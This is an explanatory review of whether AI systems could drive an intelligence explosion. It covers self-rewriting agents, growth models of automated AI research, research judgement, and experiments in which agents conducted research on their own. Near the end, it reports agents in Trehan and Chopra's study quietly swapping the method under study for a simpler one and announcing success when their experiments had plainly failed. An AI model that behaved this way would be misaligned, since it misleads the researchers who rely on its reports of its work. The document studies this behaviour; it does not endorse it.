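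The researchers chose the objective and kept fixed the language model, the rules for choosing parents, the step that proposed improvements, and the tests. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the agent's score with OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 14.2% to 30.7% after 80 rounds of rewriting its code. The original agent scored 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the evolved code added only 1.2 points to that. The evolved code helped far more on SWE-bench, where it raised the same Claude model's score from 19% to 59.5%. But the Polyglot result shows that switching to a better model can raise scores more than 80 rounds of rewriting the code around a weaker one, and this system could not build a better model. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and it is unknown whether a longer run would have kept improving the agent.

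The design also relied on the fact that rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding gets better at rewriting itself. Getting better at poetry does not help an agent rewrite itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove this limitation by making the procedure that proposes improvements part of the code that the agent can rewrite. The language model, the tasks and the scoring again stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the rule for choosing parents.

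The researchers ran the system five times on predicting which research papers conferences would accept and on designing rewards for a simulated robot. Its median score on predicting acceptances rose from 0 to 0.71, but it started at 0 only because the agent had not given its answers in the required format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task by hand scored 0.59, and the difference was not statistically significant. The new system's clearest benefit was that it did not need to be adapted by hand.

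Next, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved the evolved agents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improvement procedure and gave it 50 rounds to produce a good grader. The original procedure scored 0 and the evolved one scored 0.63. Transferring the evolved procedure without the rest of the agent gave 0.62, so nearly all the benefit came from the procedure. Among other things, it had developed a memory for recording what earlier changes had done and what to try next. This is good evidence that a system can learn to improve things in general, though part of the gain may again have come from getting the answer format right.

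The evidence for compounding is much weaker. When the system could keep rewriting its improver for 200 rounds, agents that started with the evolved procedure reached 0.64 and agents that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The head start helped the evolved agents improve sooner but did not clearly raise their final score. The score of 0.64 is barely above the 0.63 that the frozen procedure had reached in 50 rounds. The fixed language model may have set the limit, or the task may get harder at higher scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

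Other successors change different parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its descendants as well as its own score, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang mention GENOME, which alters a small set of weights added to the model, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the tests evolve along with the agents.

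### Improvement without self-rewriting

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves other programs but does not rewrite itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs go into a database from which the next proposals start. The language models, search method and evaluator stay the same, so later rounds start from better programs but the system does not get better at improving them.

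AlphaEvolve's gains could still feed back into AI. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), another survey, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and low-level code for matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's applications. Faster matrix multiplication makes the next language model cheaper to train, and that model could then propose better changes inside AlphaEvolve. This feedback would run through the company's whole development process, without any program in it reading its own code.

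The main reason to doubt that self-rewriting is necessary is that several systems could improve one another. One AI system could write training code, another could design chips and a third could check experiments, with engineers connecting their work. Each would help build better versions of the others, and progress would accelerate if the loop strength of the whole arrangement was above 1. Human science already works this way. Scientists have improved their instruments, mathematics and methods for centuries, though none of them could read or rewrite their own brain. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine edits copies and keeps the originals, so one could equally describe it as building successors, which is all Good's argument requires.

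A defender of the threshold could reply that the self-improving system is the whole laboratory, which does contain a description of itself, because its training code and its models' weights are files that its computers can copy and edit. But existing laboratories would then already meet most of the threshold's requirements. The files mainly lack the staff's knowledge and judgement, so the question becomes how much of the staff's work AI can do.

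### Who sets the test

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that people still make all the decisive choices. Even in systems that evolve, he writes, people define the possible changes, how they are generated and the score used to select which ones survive. He also writes that human researchers conceived every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025, and that every experiment in self-improvement has produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off.

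The last claim is too strong. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the lineage that led to the best agent dropped in score at round 56, then later beat all its earlier results. The agents in *Hyperagents* also rewrite the process they use to generate changes. El Louadi also argues that returns are falling, because annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But gains on an exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%, so this is weak evidence about the pace of AI progress.

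His claim about the score is better supported. People chose the goal and the initial tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine, *Hyperagents* and AlphaEvolve, and choosing them can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

Human control over the goal doesn't by itself prevent an explosion, since an automated laboratory could keep working towards a target that its owner set once. The tests are a more serious constraint because a system can reach the maximum score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent with a perfect score can no longer become a parent, since the benchmark can't measure any further improvement in its children. Someone or something then has to write a harder test that still measures the ability to build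 better AI. If only people can do that, each new generation may have to wait for them, however well the system can rewrite its own code.

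## The view that automating AI research is enough

If AI could do all the work of a laboratory's research staff, the laboratory could keep improving its AI whether or not any of its programs understood itself. On this view, the ability to do large amounts of AI research is what drives an intelligence explosion. Unlike Good's machine, the AI doesn't have to beat every person at everything, so it could be useless at law or poetry.

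Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They assume the number of chips stays fixed and ask whether progress in software, meaning everything except the chips, would keep speeding up. They use the term "software intelligence explosion" only for a self-sustaining acceleration, not a single jump in speed.

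Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same machines can run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a company able to train a leading model could run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected many millions within a few years. The number of copies rises as models grow. Under the standard recipe, a company with a hundred times more computing power trains a model ten times larger on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much computing power to run, so the machines that trained the model can run ten times as many copies as before.

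Chan and 21 co-authors, including Eth, Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, give a similar figure. They calculate that one developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but it might cost more. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first such systems may have to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect falling costs to close that gap within months or a few years.

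Chan and colleagues also think AI research may well be automated before most other work. It happens on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. An AI agent can change a training method and test whether the change helps. In biology, feedback is slower and more expensive, so an explosion in AI research skill might take longer to have an effect there.

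A workforce a thousand times larger would presumably make research much faster. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse, a world with a tenth of today's researchers, in which AI progress would probably slow dramatically. But the larger workforce would produce only a single jump in speed. For progress to keep accelerating, the automated workforce has to keep growing on the same chips, fast enough to make up for research getting harder.

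### How research speeds up research

Most work on this question uses a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI software, R is the amount of research work going on, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast, and if it is 0.3, they make progress only 8 times as fast.

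The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises if R stays the same. With a β of 0.5, each doubling of the software level cuts the growth rate by 29%.

While people do the research, R grows only when companies hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, and measure A so that doubling it lets those chips do twice as much research. R is then proportional to A, which gives:

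dA/dt ∝ A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

The loop strength is the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. For example, it is 1.1 when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5.

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β instead, which they call the returns to research, or r. In the example, r is 1.2 and the loop strength is 1.1, but r is above 1 exactly when the loop strength is. When research and software both grow steadily, r is the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling total research more than doubles the automated workforce, so the next doubling takes less time.

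Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers that write papers. At first the available chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the three doublings need only 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. When that pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

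### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate the returns to research effort before AI research is fully automated. In a period of steady growth, the returns equal the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, the returns are 2.

The table combines figures from Eth and Davidson with others that Tadepalli (2026) collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI.

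| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision, three estimates | 1.2, 1.26 and 1.4 | 0.4 to 3.6 at the widest |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | none reported |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 | none reported |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | none reported |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues rely on central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if the returns stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared.

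The data behind these figures are poor. The language-model estimate comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), and they say that work on this question has so far used flawed data and models. Most of the studies measured how much computing power it takes to *train* a system to a given standard, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how much it takes to *run* the system. Eth and Davidson argue that the two amounts tend to fall at similar rates. Research effort is also hard to count. One of the vision estimates used the number of people who had published papers in the field, without adjusting for changes in the quality of those researchers.

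A more serious problem is that researchers had more and better chips every year, so some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from running more and larger experiments. Eth and Davidson start from the efficiency data and raise the estimate, by up to a factor of two each time, for gains from work done after the main training and for entirely new abilities, which gives returns of roughly 1 to 4. They then halve the range, to between 0.5 and 2, because the chips in their scenario are fixed. These corrections are judgements, and they are larger than the distance between most of the estimates and the threshold. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming fixed chips and no deliberate effort to prevent one.

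Progress could be fast even with returns below 1. Suppose software doubles in the first month after full automation and the returns are 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think that is very roughly today's pace of improvement, including the contribution of new chips. With returns of 0.9 and a first doubling in three days, the first year would contain about five years of progress at the current rate. The acceleration would not sustain itself, but the year would come close to what Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion.

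### Why an explosion may need two kinds of progress

In the basic model, enough poor researchers can replace a good one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks AI can do and tasks only humans can do, which make up the human-only share. Research efficiency is the output per unit of computing power on the tasks AI can do. As software improves, each 1% rise in A cuts the human-only share by μ% and raises research efficiency by η%. The numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed. "Chips" here means only those that run AI researchers, not those used for experiments or training.

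Tasks also depend on one another. A thousand extra programmers can't fully make up for having nobody to interpret the results. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, describes how far extra work on one task can compensate for too little work on another, and at 0 it can't compensate at all. If L is the number of researchers, X is the AI's work measured in researchers, and h is the human-only share, total research is:

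R = [(1−h)^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + h^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This holds until R reaches L + X, the total work that people and AI can supply. After that, R stays at L + X.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, the formula gives these totals, in researchers:

| Human-only share | AI does the work of 9,000 | AI does the work of 90,000 | AI does the work of 900,000 |
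|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 5,400 | 5,800 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 64,000 | 200,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 91,000 | 870,000 |

In the top row, efficiency rises a hundredfold but total research rises by less than 40%. Total research could never exceed about 5,900, because half the tasks still depend on the same 1,000 people. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As some tasks become cheap, the tasks that stay expensive increasingly determine the total cost.

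In the first column, AI learns to do nine-tenths of the remaining human-only work, but total research stays at 10,000 because the AI has to spread the same chips over more kinds of task. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. Without those gains, the AI workforce stays the same size even as it becomes more capable.

For progress to accelerate without limit, both kinds of improvement must outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli derives two conditions:

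- Efficiency returns: λη/β must be greater than 1.
- Capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) must be greater than 1.

The smaller of the two determines whether growth eventually speeds up or slows down. The factor 1−σ appears because the human-only work puts a ceiling on total research, and that ceiling rises faster than the human-only share shrinks. When σ is 0.61, halving that share raises the ceiling almost sixfold.

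The efficiency condition is Eth and Davidson's condition applied to the cost of running AI. It would still apply if AI took over every task, since full automation removes the limit set by human labor but adds no chips. Automating AI research is therefore not enough by itself. The amount of research would jump, but whether it then kept accelerating on its own would depend on how quickly the automated researchers became more productive on the same hardware.

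Neither model requires the AI to have aims of its own. Eth and Davidson's scenario needs something close to full-process autonomy, at least for software, because their AI can do every research task. Tadepalli's model doesn't need this, because the share of research that only humans can do never quite reaches zero.

### What recent growth rates imply

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent data. The growth rates are in log points a year, on which scale 0.69 means doubling every year.

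Tadepalli averages four estimates for research efficiency. Half the weight goes to the fall in the cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. That gives 1.17, or a 3.2-fold improvement each year. The other three get a sixth each: the fall in computing power needed to train language models to a given standard (0.99), the same measure for image recognition (0.92), and an estimate limited to innovations that help equally at every scale of training (0.09). The weighted average is 0.92. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew by about 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

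That is only just above the threshold, and the result depends on the weights. Weighting all four estimates equally would give returns of 0.92. Leaving out the lowest and sharing its weight between the other two training estimates would give 1.24. The lowest estimate is hard to dismiss, because it excludes innovations that pay off more as training runs get larger, and those may contribute much less when the supply of chips is fixed. Tadepalli also mentions a broader measure of research effort that includes computing power for experiments and grows by 1.15 a year. Dividing by that growth instead of staff growth would lower the returns to 0.80.

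The capability calculation has more steps, because no one has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon as a substitute:

1. Since 2023, the time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days, which is growth of 1.93 a year.
2. About 46% of that growth came from better software and the rest from more computing power. Only the software part counts when chips are fixed.
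3. Each doubling of the time horizon moves about 60% of the remaining human-only work within AI's reach. This follows from a "tail index" of 1.31, which describes how research hours are spread over tasks of different lengths.
4. Multiplying 1.93 × 0.46 × 1.31 gives 1.16, so software progress alone cuts the human-only share by about 69% a year.
5. Dividing by (1 − 0.61) × 0.86 gives capability returns of 3.45, allowing for rounding.

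Both conditions hold at these central values, but every input is uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns.

The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions when the inputs come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Different ranges would give a different share. The draws also can't include any obstacle missing from the model, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. In addition, the data describe past AI development rather than the highly automated research the conclusion concerns.

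Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. This result is more robust because it doesn't depend on how fast research staff grew. Staff growth divides both returns, so it cancels out when they are compared. Better data would help most on efficiency growth. Knowing its true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a draw meets both conditions, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove only 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

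### How far to trust the assumptions

The capability estimate assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Real research tasks don't divide so neatly by length. Someone might need forty hours to clean a dataset by routine steps, but only ten minutes to see that the experiment it was meant for isn't worth running. If AI learned to do the cleaning but not to make that judgment, the share of work that only humans can do would stop shrinking, however long the time horizon became.

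The tasks behind the time horizons are also tidier than most research. METR, the nonprofit that measures the horizons, scores each task on sixteen kinds of messiness, such as unclear scope. The average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than 8. The calculation uses only the horizon's growth rate, so the capability returns would be the same if AI's time horizon on messy work were always a tenth as long, but lower if it grew more slowly. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. The individual ratings would be a much better basis for the estimate, but the company has published only the totals.

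The tail index is based on very little data. Tadepalli assumes that the share of research hours in tasks longer than some length T falls in proportion to T^(−1.31), a pattern known as a Pareto tail, with an index of 1.31. The fit uses 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours, so it provides almost no evidence about projects that last months. It's also unclear whether such a project is one long task or hundreds of short ones. The index falls to 0.73 if the fit starts at two hours instead of four, and to 0.52 if it starts at one hour, whereas a true Pareto tail would give about the same index each time.

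Still, the capability condition would hold despite a good deal of error in either the index or σ. Changing only the index to 0.52, or only σ to 0, would give capability returns of about 1.4. With both pessimistic values, the returns would fall below 1, to 0.54.

The assumption of constant elasticities is harder to defend over a long period. The two conditions describe the long-run outcome if each 1% improvement in software keeps having the same effects. Some improvements can only happen once, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Eth and Davidson also expect the returns to fall to zero near the physical limit of what software can do on a given set of chips, though like Chalmers they doubt that this limit lies just above human ability. Conversely, progress could speed up for several doublings even if the long-run conditions failed, but this would not count as an explosion under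 Tadepalli's test.

The last assumption is that lower cost can make up for lower quality within a task. Tadepalli rejects the idea that enough students could replace Radford, but in the new model many cheap, adequate attempts can still replace an excellent one. That's reasonable for some tasks, such as making a program faster, where an AI can write a thousand versions, time them all and keep the best. Choosing a research direction is different, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good, and making many mediocre choices doesn't amount to making an excellent one.

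This could make the estimate of 1.07 too low as well as too high. The estimate mostly measures how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed standard falls, so it misses AI that exceeds that standard. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any person. But if the tasks that only people can still do depend on research judgement, cheaper copies of today's AI will do little to replace those people.

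## The view that research judgement and efficient learning are the missing abilities

On this view, AI research is limited by the quality of decisions rather than the amount of labour. AI can already write the code for an experiment and run it. But someone still needs the research judgement to choose a worthwhile question and notice when a direction has failed, and must learn efficiently from the few large projects a laboratory can run. A system without any of these skills could run experiments constantly and make little progress.

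The argument assumes that the supply of chips is limited. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 large experiments a year, and one in twenty yields a useful improvement. It makes five improvements a year whether it has a thousand programmers or a million, unless the programmers find a way to run each experiment with fewer chips. If better judgement raises the success rate to one in five, the laboratory makes 20 improvements a year with the same chips.

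Efficient learning covers data efficiency, which is how much a system learns from each example, and continual learning, which is learning on the job. Both matter because research decisions provide few examples, and each decision takes a long time to prove right or wrong. Papers are a poor substitute for experience because they mostly describe what worked. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) points out that records of failed attempts are largely missing from AI training data.

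### Research taste as a separate quantity

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts numbers on this view. The project's forecasters call research judgement "research taste" and treat it as a separate skill from coding. Their model has three stages:

1. AI takes over all the coding at a leading AI project.
2. AI's research taste rises to the level of the best human researcher, at which point AI can do all of the project's software research.
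3. AI keeps improving itself until it nears the limits of intelligence, or until progress fizzles out for lack of computing power.

In the model, research effort is research taste multiplied by the rate at which the project runs experiments. This effort improves the software, though improvements get harder to find, as in Jones's formula. Better software has better taste, so taste is a driver of an intelligence explosion. Further gains in coding matter less and less, because the project runs short of computing power for experiments.

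The forecasters also ask whether taste alone could sustain an acceleration after full automation, with no more chips and no better coding. That depends on how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a typical researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the median case, each doubling of the factor by which AI speeds up research takes 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.74. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. In 17% of them, each doubling takes less than 0.7 times as long as the last, so if the first took six months, infinitely many would fit into 20 months.

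By this estimate, research judgement is probably not sufficient on a fixed stock of chips. But the evidence for the estimate is weak. The forecasters inferred how fast AI's taste improves from how fast AI moved through the human range on other measures. If taste is unusually hard for AI to acquire, as this view holds, that rate is too high. The model also treats a company's taste as the average of its researchers' taste, although the few who set directions probably matter far more than the others.

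Separating research taste from coding affects what a model can predict. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats the two as one skill, and METR offers it only as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated. METR notes that the AI Futures Model can also describe what happens afterwards, because it has a phase in which superhuman taste speeds up research further.

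### Two open questions and six days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can carry out a research project by themselves. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could grade the results. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed.

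Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, its own virtual machine and full web access. Each could also delegate work to subagents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave the personality paper a 2 ("Reject") and the detector paper a 1 ("Strong Reject").

The agents could handle the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the original five-day deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents also started with reasonable ideas, which both authors said resembled their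 own early approaches.

The agents handled early results poorly. The agent working on personality planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours of exploration, but dropped two of them after five hours because the first had produced some positive results. The agent working on the detector considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests. It spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that a model's internal signals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap".

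Criticism didn't lead the agents to change their approach. An AI reviewer that was given only the finished paper never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later considered decisive, such as hand-picked data, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have given the question to a subagent that had no information about the failed approach, but they rarely did.

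Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures: poor judgement of what is worth publishing, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, failure to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift away from instructions. The first three concern research judgement. The other two look more like problems of memory and planning. For example, both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent. The collaborators disagree about whether the main cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an early belief that the agents failed to revise.

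They repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a real dataset that had changed over time or circumstance, whereas the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left when it began to test one at scale. Like the Claude agent, it produced a negative result and no new contribution.

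Learning on the job was also weak in another experiment they cite. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, had leading models play a complex board game and let them keep notes on what they learned. The models played no better after 30 games.

### What a sample of two can show

Two rejections are too few to show much about how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". If that were the true success rate, and the two results were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time. Even with a success rate of 75%, both would fail about 6% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence only against near-perfect reliability.

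The logs are more informative than the scores because they record how the agents failed. The same pattern appeared in both main runs, two earlier pilot runs and the run with GPT-5.6 Sol. But all five runs used the same two questions, so the pattern may be partly due to those questions. The agents also had to produce a paper and had no way to report that the question remained open, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results.

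The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They have released the reviews, along with the logs for cases where the original paper is public, so that others can check their interpretation.

There was no human comparison either, since nobody asked a researcher to answer one of these questions in six days. The original researchers had months and far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the Claude agents left resources unused and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not to how few there were. That is a good answer for the Claude runs but a weaker one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of money.

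Trehan and Chopra had seen similar failures in older systems. They built a chain of six agents, mostly using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for ideas and planning, and Claude for coding, and gave it four research ideas. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper on why one method of detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards doesn't work. The paper was accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

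In one failed attempt, an agent went on to test a hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below established results, which made any comparison meaningless. In another, training took too long, so the agent replaced the method under study with a simpler one. The agents also announced success when their experiments had plainly failed. The agents in the later study instead dropped attractive claims that their tests didn't support. This may mean newer systems report failure more accurately but still make poor choices about what to do next. The two set-ups differ too much to be sure. Trehan and Chopra also tried each idea only once or twice, and people selected the ideas and ended most of the failed experiments.

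### Where AI already beats researchers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports very different results. The company asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible, while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't translate into an equal gain in real training. But the task stayed the same, so the improvement from one model to the next is informative.

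The company also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem took a detour. Claude models saw only the work before the detour and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

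The company deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If all decisions were of these two kinds, more than two-thirds would have to have room for improvement for Claude to win half the comparisons. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models faced the same moments. With 129 moments, though, chance alone could shift either figure by about eight points.

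These were also fairly small decisions, such as what to try next when a training run keeps crashing. Making them well is some evidence of research judgement, but it doesn't show that a model would give up on a week's work at the right time.

### Whether the difference lies in checking

A timer and correctness tests can score a faster program within minutes. Developers can therefore train a model on huge numbers of scored attempts, and an agent can see at once whether a change has helped. A research paper, by contrast, may take an expert days to assess. If this difference explains the results, AI will keep improving fast at research tasks that are quick to check and more slowly at the rest.

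The strongest support comes from a project that gave agents a score to improve but let them choose the method. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work out how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. So agents can choose their own experiments successfully when they have a score to measure their progress. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so a high score didn't guarantee a useful discovery.

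Research judgement is hard to score because experts disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to rate AI-written research proposals. When two proposals answered the same prompt, the researchers agreed on the better one 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when they discussed their ratings in pairs and the analysis kept only confident judgements. Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 pairs with a clear difference in quality, and they estimate that experts would score 77% on it. AI models scored between 41% and 60%, and only the best, Claude Fable 5, did better than chance.

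That leaves developers with little to train on. A model that learned to predict one researcher's first impressions would often be wrong about the next researcher's, and even a consensus of experts could be wrong about which project would succeed. AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing score. Those that Kirgis and colleagues used kept rejecting bad papers, but there were no good papers to accept, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

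The ability to check results against a score probably explains much of the difference, but these experiments don't isolate its effect because none of them gave the same agents the same question with and without a score. The tasks also varied in length, and the model that did best on training code was not the one that failed to write publishable papers.

### Narrow abilities and temporary spurts

Cunningham and colleagues model what happens if AI improves at only some things. One version of the model separates the "narrow" capability that helps to find better algorithms from the "broad" capabilities that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow kind feeds back into research, so broad capabilities don't count towards loop strength. Algorithms could therefore improve at an accelerating pace while AI remained mediocre at most other work. Broad capabilities would accelerate too if better algorithms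 kept raising them by as much as before. That might not happen if, for example, broad capabilities depended on data that nobody had collected.

This distinction doesn't settle whether research judgement is necessary. If finding better algorithms takes good judgement, judgement is part of the narrow capability, and AI that lacks it will have a weaker effect on research. A second version of the model shows how misleading the early stages could then be.

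Suppose that training requires two processes and that their computing costs add up. If A₁ is the efficiency of the first process, A₂ that of the second and A the overall efficiency, then:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Each term is the amount of resources one process requires. AI helps to improve only the second process, and the first stays as it is. Suppose the first requires 10 units and the second 90. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that AI capability rises in proportion to A, and that A₂ improves at a rate proportional to A₂^0.3 × A². The last two columns of the table show values relative to the start.

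| Efficiency of the second process | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Percentage growth rate of overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times better | 55 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 times better | 32.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 times better | 19 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| 100 times better | 10.9 | 9.2 | 0.3 |

The growth rate at first roughly triples with no more staff or chips in the laboratory, which looks like the beginning of an explosion. It peaks when the second process is about seven times better than at the start, and later falls to less than a third of its original value. Overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold, because the first process still costs 10 units. At the start, the second process makes up 90% of the cost, so a 1% improvement in it raises overall efficiency by 0.9%. Once the process is 100 times better, it makes up only 8% of the cost, and the same improvement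 adds less than 0.1%.

The spurt would stall even sooner if the second process had little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that today's feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration anyway. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model cheaper to run. A new architecture is much harder to check, because finding out whether it is any good may take a large training run. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up came from easily checked work, so it could be part of such a spurt.

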